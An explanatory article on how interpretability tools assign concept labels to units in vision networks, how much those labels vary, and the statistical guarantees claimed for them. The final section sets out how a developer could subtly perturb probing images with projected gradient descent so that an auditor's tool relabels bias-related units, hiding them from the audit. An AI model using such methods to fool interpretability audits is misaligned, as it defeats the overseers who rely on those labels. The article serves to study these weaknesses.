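# Adversarial corruption of neuron explanations in vision models

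## How a unit in a vision model is given a label

Image-recognition networks contain thousands of internal components, each of which responds more strongly to some pictures than to others. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, use tools that attach a short description, such as "buses" or "patches of grass near animals", to a single component. An engineer might use these descriptions to find out why a classifier fails on certain photographs, and an auditor might search them for components that respond to faces or skin colour.

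When a tool reports that a component of a vision model detects buses, it has produced that label through a procedure with several parts. Researchers have shown that they can falsify the label by altering the network or the images the procedure uses. To judge whether to believe a label, one first needs to know how the procedure works.

For example, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) reports that two quite different labelling tools both gave the label "buses" to unit 191 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. VGG-16 is an older, much-studied network, and this version was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

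### Units, activation maps and the probing dataset

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of values that shows where in the image the filter responds and how strongly. The same weights produce every value in a channel, so researchers usually treat the whole channel as a single neuron or unit. "Unit" is the more convenient term because it also covers a single neuron in a layer without a grid, and a direction in a layer's activations. The grid of values for one image is the unit's activation map. The layer that contains unit 191 has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 by 14 map for a photograph of standard size.

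A single unit need not represent any concept, because a layer could spread "bus" over hundreds of units, none of them specific to buses. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* on a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, another early network. They rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, and undid the rotation afterwards so that the network classified images exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so individual units match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

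Some of these units also affect how the model classifies images. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) forced four units of a VGG-16 scene classifier, labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, to output zero. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

To find out what a unit responds to, labelling methods run a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the unit's activation map for each image. The probing dataset can be different from the training data, such as a public benchmark or images that the network's user supplies.

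### Threshold, mask, comparison

Srivastava and colleagues showed that the main labelling methods follow the same three basic steps. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the clearest example.

The method first pools the unit's values from every position in every image and sets an activation threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. Broden, the probing dataset for Network Dissection, has about 63,000 images. At 196 values per image, unit 191 produces roughly 12 million values, of which about 62,000 count as active.

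In the second step, the method enlarges each coarse activation map to the size of a concept mask by interpolating between neighbouring values. It then converts the enlarged map into a binary mask, with ones where the map reaches the threshold and zeros elsewhere.

Step three compares those regions with concepts and keeps the most similar one. For this, Network Dissection needs to know where every concept appears in every image. Broden supplies that. It merges several datasets in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and adds scenes and textures (which apply to whole images) and colours. The similarity score is intersection over union, or IoU, the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. For a unit *k* and a concept *c*, with unit masks *M* and concept masks *L*, the method sums over the images *x*:

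$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

In a toy example, a unit has 100 active pixels, the "bus" masks cover 120 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both. The union is 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels, so the IoU for "bus" is 60/160 = 0.375. The "bed" masks cover 150 pixels and share only 10 with the unit, so the union is 240 pixels and the IoU is 10/240, or about 0.042. The unit is labeled "bus" because "bus" has the higher IoU.

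Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. By that rule, the toy unit is also a bed detector, though only barely. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked one, so the published label omits the second-ranked concept and the gap between the two scores.

IoU also understates how well a unit detects whether an object is present, because it measures how closely the unit's active area matches the object's outline. In the 2020 work, unit 150 of a scene classifier was labeled "airplane" with an IoU of only 9.0%. When Bau and colleagues tested that unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, a simple cut-off on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The IoU is low partly because that version of the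 method keeps only the top 1% of activation values. If airplanes filled 5% of all pixels and every active pixel fell on an airplane, the IoU would still be only 20%, because the unit would mark only part of each airplane while the mask covers all of it.

The 2017 study tested its labels by asking crowd workers whether each one described most of 15 image patches for the unit. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on some description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the mismatches are closer to differences of vocabulary than to errors. For one unit in a middle layer, the method returned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A crosswalk is a set of horizontal lines, but someone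 relying on the label would draw quite different conclusions from the two descriptions.

A deeper problem is that the list of concepts is fixed. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden cannot be labelled correctly and may be given a related concept instead. The 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically. This widened the list to 1,825 concepts and let the researchers probe units with ordinary photographs, but the list was still fixed.

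### Captions and word lists

Many units respond to things that no single dictionary word covers. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give the example of a unit that activates on grass only when an animal is nearby. Their method, MILAN, writes a phrase for each unit instead of picking a label from a list.

MILAN summarises a unit by its top images, the 15 real images that activate it most strongly, each with a mask over the active region. Two models then score possible descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person shown the set of masked images E would write description d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

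$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The subtraction penalises phrases that fit everything. Suppose people would write "objects" with probability 0.05 both for this image set and for units in general. Its score is zero. If they would write "buses" with probability 0.04 for this set but 0.001 for units in general, its score is log 40, about 3.7. "Buses" therefore scores higher, although the captioning model alone would have ranked "objects" above it. In practice the full penalty yields ungrammatical phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply the subtracted term by 0.2 and apply the formula only to the captioning model's 50 or so best candidates. "Buses" still scores higher in this example with the reduced penalty.

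Both models learned from descriptions written by crowd workers. Three workers described the top images of each unit, for about 20,000 units from seven networks. MILAN's labels agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's did on all four networks where the team compared them. But MILAN's vocabulary is limited by those annotations, and its failures reflect this. When given unfamiliar content, it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes. In other cases it used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the marked region.

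*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for hand-marked concepts. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from captioned pictures to place an image and a matching text close together in a shared space. The user supplies any set of images and any list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits every image, which gives one column of numbers per word. Averaging the unit's activation map for each image gives a column for the unit. The label is the word whose column best matches the unit's. Plain cosine similarity did poorly at measuring this match, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit, so the method uses a variant of MILAN's mutual-information score.

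The method is fast, taking about four minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50 (a later and deeper network). But the averaging discards where in the image the unit responded, so a unit that responds to wheels can be hard to tell from one that responds to whole buses. Oikarinen and Weng note that their method sometimes returns a higher-level concept than the unit warrants.

They also ran a test that bears on how far to trust such labels. It used a classifier's final layer, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one named class. They labelled the same network three times and measured how close the labels came in meaning to the class names, on a scale where 1 is identical. With a list of 20,000 common English words and ImageNet's validation photographs, the score was 0.53. Replacing the photographs with the small pictures of CIFAR-100, another public dataset, lowered it to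 0.37. Keeping the ImageNet photographs but using the class names as the word list raised it to 0.97.

### Language models and generated images

The methods described so far all use a fixed probing dataset. If buses in that dataset always stand on asphalt, these methods cannot distinguish a bus unit from an asphalt unit. Newer pipelines try to tell such units apart by making new images and checking how the unit responds.

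*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Describe-and-Dissect. It collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, together with crops of the regions where the unit was active, and a captioning model describes each one. A language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate, and the network processes them. The method chooses the label mainly by how highly each candidate's pictures rank in the unit's activations, with some weight given to their resemblance to the original top images.

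*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, in which a vision-language model investigates a unit by writing short programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. It can retrieve the 15 images that activate the unit most, generate images from a text prompt, edit existing images and measure the unit's activations. In one experiment the agent compared a bowtie on a pet with a bowtie on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse. None of the older methods could make such controlled comparisons. On three networks, MAIA's labels predicted activations on new images better than MILAN's, and often about as well as those of human experts using the same tools. The researchers report that the agent still needed human steering because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few examples.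 To limit the bias, they let it pass images to a new copy of the model that had no knowledge of the earlier experiments.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels units with a simpler loop. It keeps a scored list of concepts for each unit, starting with the five ImageNet class names that activate the unit most and five random ones. A small language model uses the list to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader summary concept, which is also scored, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly than either. On average, 25% of the final labels came from the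 language model rather than the starting vocabulary, which is a fair measure of how often a fixed list of class names misses a better label.

However, LINE cannot give a high score to a concept that its generator cannot produce, and its loop can miss a concept far from its starting list. It failed to identify one feature that responds to graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to a scoreboard seeded with unrelated class names.

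Whether the extra steps give better labels depends on how the labels are evaluated. In the crowd study by Bai and colleagues, raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival's. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored labels by AUROC, the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to one without it. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.85, the much simpler CLIP-Dissect 0.87, and LINE 0.97. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that cropping lowered Describe-and-Dissect's score, since fragments of images are hard to caption. But Describe-and-Dissect scored well above CLIP-Dissect on a second measure, the correlation between a unit's activations and the label's fit across a whole set of real images. LINE scored highest on both measures for that network.

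### Synthetic images and learned directions

Researchers can also study a unit without a probing dataset. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. A person then looks at the resulting synthetic image, called a feature visualization, and decides what it shows, often with the top images alongside. This method can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. Without constraints, however, the optimization produces high-frequency noise that the network responds to strongly but that means nothing to a viewer. Practitioners therefore blur or jitter the image during optimization, or keep it close to natural images by other means, and their choice of constraint affects the result.

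Feature visualizations also exposed a problem for anyone who wants one label per unit. One unit in Olah and colleagues' network responded to cats, foxes and cars. Sparse autoencoders are the currently popular remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock. In the notation of *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the reconstruction is

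$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j$$

where each *n* is a fixed direction, *f* is the strength with which the input activates it, *b* is a constant, and most of the *f* values are zero. Each direction then serves as a unit, in the hope that it stands for one concept where the original neurons mixed several. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that such directions are easier to interpret than the raw neurons.

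Tools for labelling neurons can also be used to label directions. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the same labelling procedure to convolutional channels and sparse-autoencoder features, and *AnyBottle* (2026) labels such features with a MAIA-style agent limited to 25 rounds. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains CLIP to have sparse features that both text and images activate, then labels each feature with the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of nearly 100,000.

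### What a label depends on besides the unit

Labelling methods calculate a unit's label from the unit itself, the probing images, the network's weights and a labelling model, meaning whatever supplies and scores the words. The methods differ a good deal in how much they take from outside the network.

| Method | Images behind the label | Source of the words and masks |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Broden | Human annotators' masks and names |
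| Network Dissection (2020) | Validation photographs | Segmentation model |
| MILAN | 15 top images | Captioning and language models trained on human descriptions |
| CLIP-Dissect | Any image set | CLIP and a word list |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Top images, crops, generated images | BLIP captions, GPT-3.5 summary, Stable Diffusion, CLIP |
| MAIA | Top images, generated and edited images | GPT-4V, Stable Diffusion, Instruct-Pix2Pix |
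| LINE | ImageNet photographs, then generated images | Llama 3.1 8B and Stable Diffusion XL |

Corruption can enter at any of the three. In the older methods, the probing images both set the threshold and supply the regions above it. Because the threshold is relative, someone who changes part of the image set can shift what counts as active in the rest. Every unit whose response varies also has a top 0.5%, even if it responds to nothing nameable, so a search for the best-matching concept will always return one unless a cut-off such as 0.04 rules out weak matches.

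The activation maps of a unit deep in the network depend on the weights in all the layers before it as well as on its own filter, so retraining an early layer can change those maps even if the unit's own weights stay the same.

The labelling model can be wrong even when nobody interferes, as MILAN was about the brass instruments. Generated images reduce the dependence on the probing dataset, but using them means trusting the output of another model.

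The effect of tampering depends on which of these inputs it changes. A label is faithful when it matches what the unit responds to on ordinary images. Suppose someone tampers with the bus photographs in a probing dataset so that the tool changes unit 191's label from "buses" to "beds". The new label is false because the unit still responds to ordinary buses, and running the tool on clean photographs will restore the old one. If someone instead retrains the network until unit 191 responds to beds, the label "beds" is correct, and clean photographs will not bring back "buses". Retraining can also produce a false label if it changes the unit's response only on the few images that the labelling method inspects.

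## How much labels change without tampering

If an auditor runs Network Dissection on the probing images a developer supplied and then on another copy of those images, some units may get different labels. The difference is suspicious only if it is larger than what occurs without tampering. Noise in the files, the choice of photographs sampled, and the large differences in content between public datasets can all change labels. Researchers have measured each of these effects, but only on a handful of networks.

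### Random noise

Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the probing images for their VGG-16 scene classifier, reran Network Dissection and MILAN, and counted the units whose labels changed. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05 of a pixel's full range, or about 3 to 13 brightness steps out of 255 in an ordinary image file. Even the strongest noise did not visibly change the images.

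The table gives the share of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer whose label changed.

| Share of images with noise | Network Dissection, noise 0.02 | Network Dissection, noise 0.05 | MILAN, noise 0.02 | MILAN, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| 60% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 27.3% |
| 100% | 6.1% | 17.6% | 28.7% | 41.8% |

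According to the paper's abstract, noise of 0.02 can change the labels of up to 28% of units. That figure is for MILAN, though people often quote it as if it applied to labelling methods in general. At the same noise level, 147 of 512 labels changed with MILAN and 31 with Network Dissection. The difference is proportionally larger with noise of only 0.01 on every image, where 94 labels changed with MILAN and 4 with Network Dissection.

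Part of the gap probably arises because MILAN describes a unit from only 15 top images, so a slight reshuffling at the top of the ranking can replace several of them, whereas Network Dissection pools tens of thousands of images. But the two methods were also tested on different data, Network Dissection on Broden and MILAN on 36,500 validation photographs, and the two counts use different rules for what a change is. MILAN's figures also rise unevenly as more images receive noise. At noise of 0.05, adding noise to the last fifth of the images raises the share of changed descriptions by more than 14 percentage points, so scaling up a partial run is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of full noise.

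The share of labels that change also depends on the kind of noise. In the same layer, at a nominal level of 0.02, uniform noise changed 1.2% of Network Dissection's labels and Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5%. The "6%" for Network Dissection is therefore one point in a range from about 1% to 12%. At 0.05, uniform noise changed 21.7% of the labels and Bernoulli noise changed 41.6%.

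Noise changes labels more in deeper layers. With Gaussian noise of 0.05, Network Dissection changed no labels in the earlier layers tested, fewer than 1% in the third block of the network, 6% in the fourth and 18% in the fifth. MILAN's descriptions changed throughout the network, with an average similarity between old and new descriptions of 0.84 in the first block and 0.74 in the last, where 1 means identical wording. An auditor can therefore treat a changed MILAN description in the last layer as ordinary, but a changed Network Dissection label in an early layer is unusual, at least for this network.

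### When a MILAN description counts as changed

For Network Dissection, any switch to another label on its list counts as a change, even if the two labels are close in meaning. MILAN writes free phrases, and a switch from "vehicle windows" to "car windows" should not count as a change. Srivastava and colleagues therefore used the F1-BERT score, which compares two phrases by matching their words according to how similarly a language model represents them. They counted a description as changed if it scored 0.642 or lower against the original.

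To find that cut-off, they judged by hand whether the original and altered descriptions in 500 random pairs meant the same thing, then chose the score at which false positives and false negatives were equal in number. Because the two kinds of error cancel, the total share of changed descriptions comes out right for a collection like those 500 pairs, even though some individual verdicts are wrong. The errors may not cancel in a collection with a different mix of real changes and rewordings. The team does not report how many errors remain at the cut-off.

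The examples they published, which come from deliberate perturbations rather than random noise, suggest that there are quite a few:

- "Doors" and "buildings" score 0.604, which counts as a change. "Doors" and "wall" score 0.858, which does not. It is hard to think of a purpose for which the first difference matters and the second doesn't.
- "Blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" score 0.552 and count as a change, although a unit that responds to blue areas would respond to blue skies. The second phrase is narrower, and both could be fair descriptions of the same 15 images.
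- "Containers" and "circular object" (0.638) fall just below the line, and "the top of round objects" and "circular shaped objects" (0.659) just above it.
- "Vertical lines" and "fencing" score 0.327, the lowest of the set, yet a fence is largely a row of vertical lines.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports the same kind of score for human descriptions. People who described the same unit had an average agreement of 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. MILAN's agreement with people was 0.31 to 0.38 on networks it had not learned from. The two papers may calculate the score with different settings, so the comparison is rough, but under the 0.642 rule, two people's descriptions of the same pictures would usually count as different labels.

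MILAN uses the same captioning model before and after the noise is added, so a new phrase still generally means that the noise changed the selected images or their masks. But the 29% and 42% measure how often the wording changes by more than a threshold, and an unknown share of those changes are between two acceptable phrases for the same unit. Anyone who relies on such a count should read a sample of the phrase pairs.

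### Resampling the probing dataset

Noise disturbs the images but keeps the collection the same. A different worry is that the label depends on which photographs happened to be in the collection. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique for estimating how much a result would vary from sample to sample. Their procedure works with any labelling method:

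1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset at random, putting each image back after drawing it. The new dataset contains about 63% of the original images, some of them more than once.
2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the unit's label.
3. Repeat this *K* times (they used 100) and calculate the share of runs that produced each label.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. The result is a "prediction set" of candidate labels in place of a single one.

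On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a unit's most frequent label appeared in 79.2% of runs on average with Network Dissection and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. About two labels covered 90% of the runs with Network Dissection, and about three with CLIP-Dissect. Even with Network Dissection, the steadier method, about one resample in five gives a typical unit a label other than its most frequent one.

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is steadier because it uses where in the image the neuron responds. That explanation is incomplete, because which method is steadier depends on the network. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the most frequent label appeared in 91.3% of runs for Network Dissection and 51.2% for CLIP-Dissect. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 27.8% and 53.7%. An auditor who used the ResNet-50 baseline for a ConvNeXt would badly misjudge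 how much labels normally change.

The procedure also treats near-synonyms as different labels, so a unit labeled "car" in some runs and "vehicle" in others looks unstable even though the difference is unimportant. As with MILAN's phrases, which labels a unit receives matters more than how many.

The bootstrap requires the network to process each image only once, since every resample can reuse the stored activations. On a ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect with Broden's 1,198 concepts and more than doubled it with a list of 20,000 words.

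The bootstrap cannot reveal a fault in the probing dataset itself, such as buses that always appear on asphalt, because every resample has the same fault. This also applies to altered images. If 5% of the probing dataset is corrupt, about 5% of each resample is too, and all 100 runs may produce the same false label.

### How far the measured score can be from the true one

Yan and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that comes from using a limited number of images. The true similarity between a unit and a concept is the value one would get from the whole distribution of images behind the probing dataset. A method that searches a long list is likely to find some concept that scores well by luck, so the bound has to hold for every concept on the list at once. It achieves this by dividing the permitted probability of failure, δ, equally among the concepts. With *n* images and a list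 of |*C*| concepts, the result for accuracy (the share of images on which unit and concept are both present or both absent) is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no measured score is further from its true value than

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, 2|*C*|/δ is 2,000/0.05 = 40,000. The natural logarithm of 40,000 is 10.6, so the error is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. The chosen label can fall short of the best concept on the list by up to twice that, 0.046, because the chosen label's estimated score may be too high and the best concept's too low.

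Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 10 images out of 10,000 that contain a flute. The label "flute" has an accuracy of 1. A label for something that appears in none of the images has an accuracy of 0.999, because the unit doesn't fire on the other 9,990 images and the concept is absent from them. The perfect label and the useless one differ by only 0.001, much less than the error of 0.023 that the bound allows.

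*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes two tests for this kind of problem. Both start with the correct concept for a unit. The first removes half of the concept's positive labels at random, and the second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many. A sensible score should drop in both tests. Averaged over vision and language models, accuracy dropped noticeably for only 24% of units in the first test and 70% in the second, while IoU dropped for 94% and nearly 100%. AUROC dropped for 95% in the first test but only 59% in the second, so it often fails to penalise a label that is too broad.

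AUROC does at least use the ranking of the unit's activations, and it doesn't reward a label merely for being rare. The cost is a much weaker guarantee:

$$r_{\text{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

Here ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. For a concept in 1 image out of 1,000, with the other numbers as before, the denominator is about 20 and the error is about 0.73. A measured AUROC of 0.97 would then be compatible with a true value of 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is chance. Reducing the error to 0.05 would require about 2.1 million images.

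The error for IoU falls in between. Only images where the unit is active or the concept is present count towards IoU. If 500 of the 10,000 images do, the error is about 0.10, more than twice Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Network Dissection calculates IoU over pixels, but pixels from the same photograph are far from independent, so having millions of them doesn't make up for having too few photographs.

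These are worst-case figures, so real errors can be smaller. Yan and colleagues checked the formulas on simulated units and found that errors shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theory predicts. AUROC did much worse than IoU in the simulation when the concept appeared in 1 image out of 1,000, but it did considerably better on the final layer of a real ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. A large bound therefore means that the sample size alone can't guarantee the label, and it isn't evidence that the label is wrong.

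### The guarantee for prediction sets

Yan and colleagues also claim that the bootstrap's set of candidate labels contains the right concept with a guaranteed probability. They assume that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. From this margin and the bound above, they derive *p*, the chance that a single run picks a wrong label. The paper gives one formula for the guarantee in the main text and a different one in the appendix, and neither follows from the argument.

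The argument itself is short. Let *k* be the number of runs, out of *K*, whose label is in the set. If the right concept is missing from the set, then all *k* of those runs picked something else. The set can therefore miss the right concept only if at least *k* runs went wrong. If the runs were independent, the probability that the set contains the right concept would be at least

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

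With *K* = 100 and *k* = 95, this sum covers every outcome with up to 94 wrong runs. The formula in the main text stops at *K* − *k* − 1, or 4 wrong runs. It is still a true lower bound under the same assumptions, but it is needlessly weak. For *p* = 0.1 it gives 2%, while the full sum gives practically 100%. The appendix keeps the limit of 4 but swaps *p* and 1 − *p*, which adds up the wrong end of the distribution, so the resulting "guarantee" grows as the labelling method gets worse.

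The corrected sum still has a more serious problem, which is that it assumes the runs are independent. It would give 94% coverage even if each run had a 90% chance of being wrong. All 100 resamples come from one probing dataset, so if that dataset is misleading, the runs will be wrong together, and drawing more resamples won't help.

A weaker guarantee holds without independence. If each run goes wrong with probability at most *p*, the expected number of wrong runs is at most *Kp*, and by Markov's inequality the chance of *k* or more wrong runs is at most *Kp*/*k*. A set that covers at least 95 of 100 runs can miss the right concept only if all the runs it covers are wrong, so it contains the right concept with probability at least 1 − 1.05*p*, which is about 89% for *p* = 0.1 and 5% for *p* = 0.9. This bound still assumes that *p* applies to a resample, whereas the proof establishes it only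 for a fresh sample from the true distribution. For now, an auditor should read the prediction set as a description of how much the label varies, without a coverage probability.

### When the images come from somewhere else

The bound on the measured score has a sounder proof, but it assumes that the probing images are independent draws from the true distribution, as Yan and colleagues state on their project page. Tampering violates this assumption. The formula uses the number of images, the number of concepts and the confidence level, plus the frequency of the concept for AUROC. It doesn't account for who chose the images or what they did to them, so it gives 0.023 for both a clean dataset and a corrupt one.

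Someone who alters 500 of the 10,000 images can shift the measured accuracy by as much as 0.05, more than double the supposed maximum error. AUROC is more vulnerable. If only 10 images contain the concept, altering those 10 so that the unit no longer responds to them can lower the measured AUROC from near 1 to near 0. Collecting more images doesn't help if the same fraction of them is corrupt, because the bound then applies to similarity on the altered distribution, which is of no interest to the auditor.

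The assumption can also fail without an attacker, since few probing datasets are a random sample of the images a model will process in use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on one scene classifier, a ResNet-18, with two probing datasets from Broden: ADE20k, with about 20,000 images, and Pascal, with about 10,000. In one layer, 123 units passed the IoU cut-off with both datasets. Of these, 60 (49%) received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 (56%) according to the appendix.

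Some of the other pairs amount to the same label, such as "autobus" and "bus". But unit 239 was "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal, and unit 384 was "washer" on one dataset and "bicycle" on the other. The scores help decide between labels for unit 257, since "tent" barely passed the cut-off on ADE20k with an IoU of 0.042, while "bus" reached 0.279 on Pascal. They don't help with unit 446, because "pool table" at 0.193 and "tv" at 0.086 are both well above the cut-off.

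Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels changed because these units respond to both concepts, but only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both labels. Naming differences between the datasets weaken this check. Several units labelled "bus" using Pascal have an IoU of exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20k, perhaps mainly because ADE20k's word for a bus is "autobus". The datasets' images also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room.

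Directions in a layer's activations are no more reliable than single channels. For 32 common concepts, the team used each of two datasets to find the direction that best separates images with the concept from images without it. The directions worked well on their own datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

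Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing images that resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrain the classifier's final layer on the probing images and check how well it reproduces the original model's predictions. The retrained layer scored 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so neither dataset is close to the data this model learned from. Half the labels in a layer can differ between two clean datasets, so a mismatch between a developer's probing dataset and a public one is evidence of tampering only when the two should contain the same images.

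CLIP-Dissect lets one keep the word list fixed and change only the images, which makes their effect easier to isolate. Oikarinen and Weng did this by replacing ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100 pictures, and they got worse labels.

The same dependence appears in language models. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of BERT, an early language model, in four text datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were historical statements that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

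Random directions in BERT's activations produced recognisable patterns in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for random sets of sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets before settling on an interpretation. The parallel with vision models is only partial, because Network Dissection's rotation test on AlexNet found far fewer concepts for random directions than for real neurons.

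## How altered probing images change a label

Srivastava and colleagues also tested how far someone can change labels on purpose, rather than by accident through noise or resampling. They describe an auditor who checks a vision model for bias by looking for units that respond to particular skin colours. No auditor can collect suitable photographs for every model and task, so this one uses probing images from the developer and checks them by eye for signs of tampering. If the model contains such units, the developer has a motive to alter the images so that the units get harmless labels, while keeping the changes too faint to notice.

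Someone other than the developer could also alter the images, for example by intercepting the files on their way to the auditor. But the method has to calculate how each pixel affects the unit, which requires a copy of the network, and only the developer is sure to have one.

### Lowering one concept and raising another

Ideally, the attacker would find the smallest pixel changes that give the unit a different label. That problem is hard to solve directly. The labelling method applies a threshold and then picks the highest score, so a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the label as it was and gives no clue about what to change next. Srivastava and colleagues therefore work with a quantity that varies smoothly with every pixel: the unit's average activation over the part of an image where a concept appears. To turn "bus" into "bed", they look for a perturbation δ to each photograph *x*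 that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \bar a_{\text{bus}}(x+\delta) - \bar a_{\text{bed}}(x+\delta)$$

Here *ā* with the subscript "bus" is the unit's activation map, enlarged to the size of the photograph and averaged over the pixels that show a bus. The other term is the same average for beds. The condition under "min" limits the change in any pixel value to ε, the perturbation size. With ε = 3/255, no value changes by more than 3 brightness steps. A photograph with a bus but no bed has no bed pixels, so only the bus term applies.

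The team solves this with projected gradient descent, a standard way of making adversarial images:

1. Calculate, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the difference in the formula.
2. Move every value a small step in that direction.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
4. Repeat.

The network's weights stay the same throughout, so the unit still responds to ordinary buses.

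In the earlier toy example, 60 of the unit's 100 active pixels fell on the 120 "bus" pixels and 10 on the 150 "bed" pixels. Suppose the perturbation cuts the unit's overlap with "bus" to 15 pixels and raises its overlap with "bed" to 70. The union for "bus" is then 100 + 120 − 15 = 205 pixels, so its IoU drops from 0.375 to 15/205, or about 0.07. The union for "bed" is 100 + 150 − 70 = 180 pixels, so its IoU rises from 0.04 to 70/180, or about 0.39. The unit gets the label "bed", with a slightly higher IoU than "bus" had before.

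Lowering only the bus activations would not have changed the label. With 15 pixels on buses and still only 10 on beds, the scores would be 0.07 for "bus" and 0.04 for "bed". Srivastava and colleagues saw the same thing in VGG-16. When they only lowered the original concept, no labels changed in the first two blocks, and about 54% changed in the last block at ε = 4/255. When they also raised a randomly chosen concept, 96% changed in the last block. The percentages suggest that they tested lowering alone on only about 13 to 15 units per layer, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

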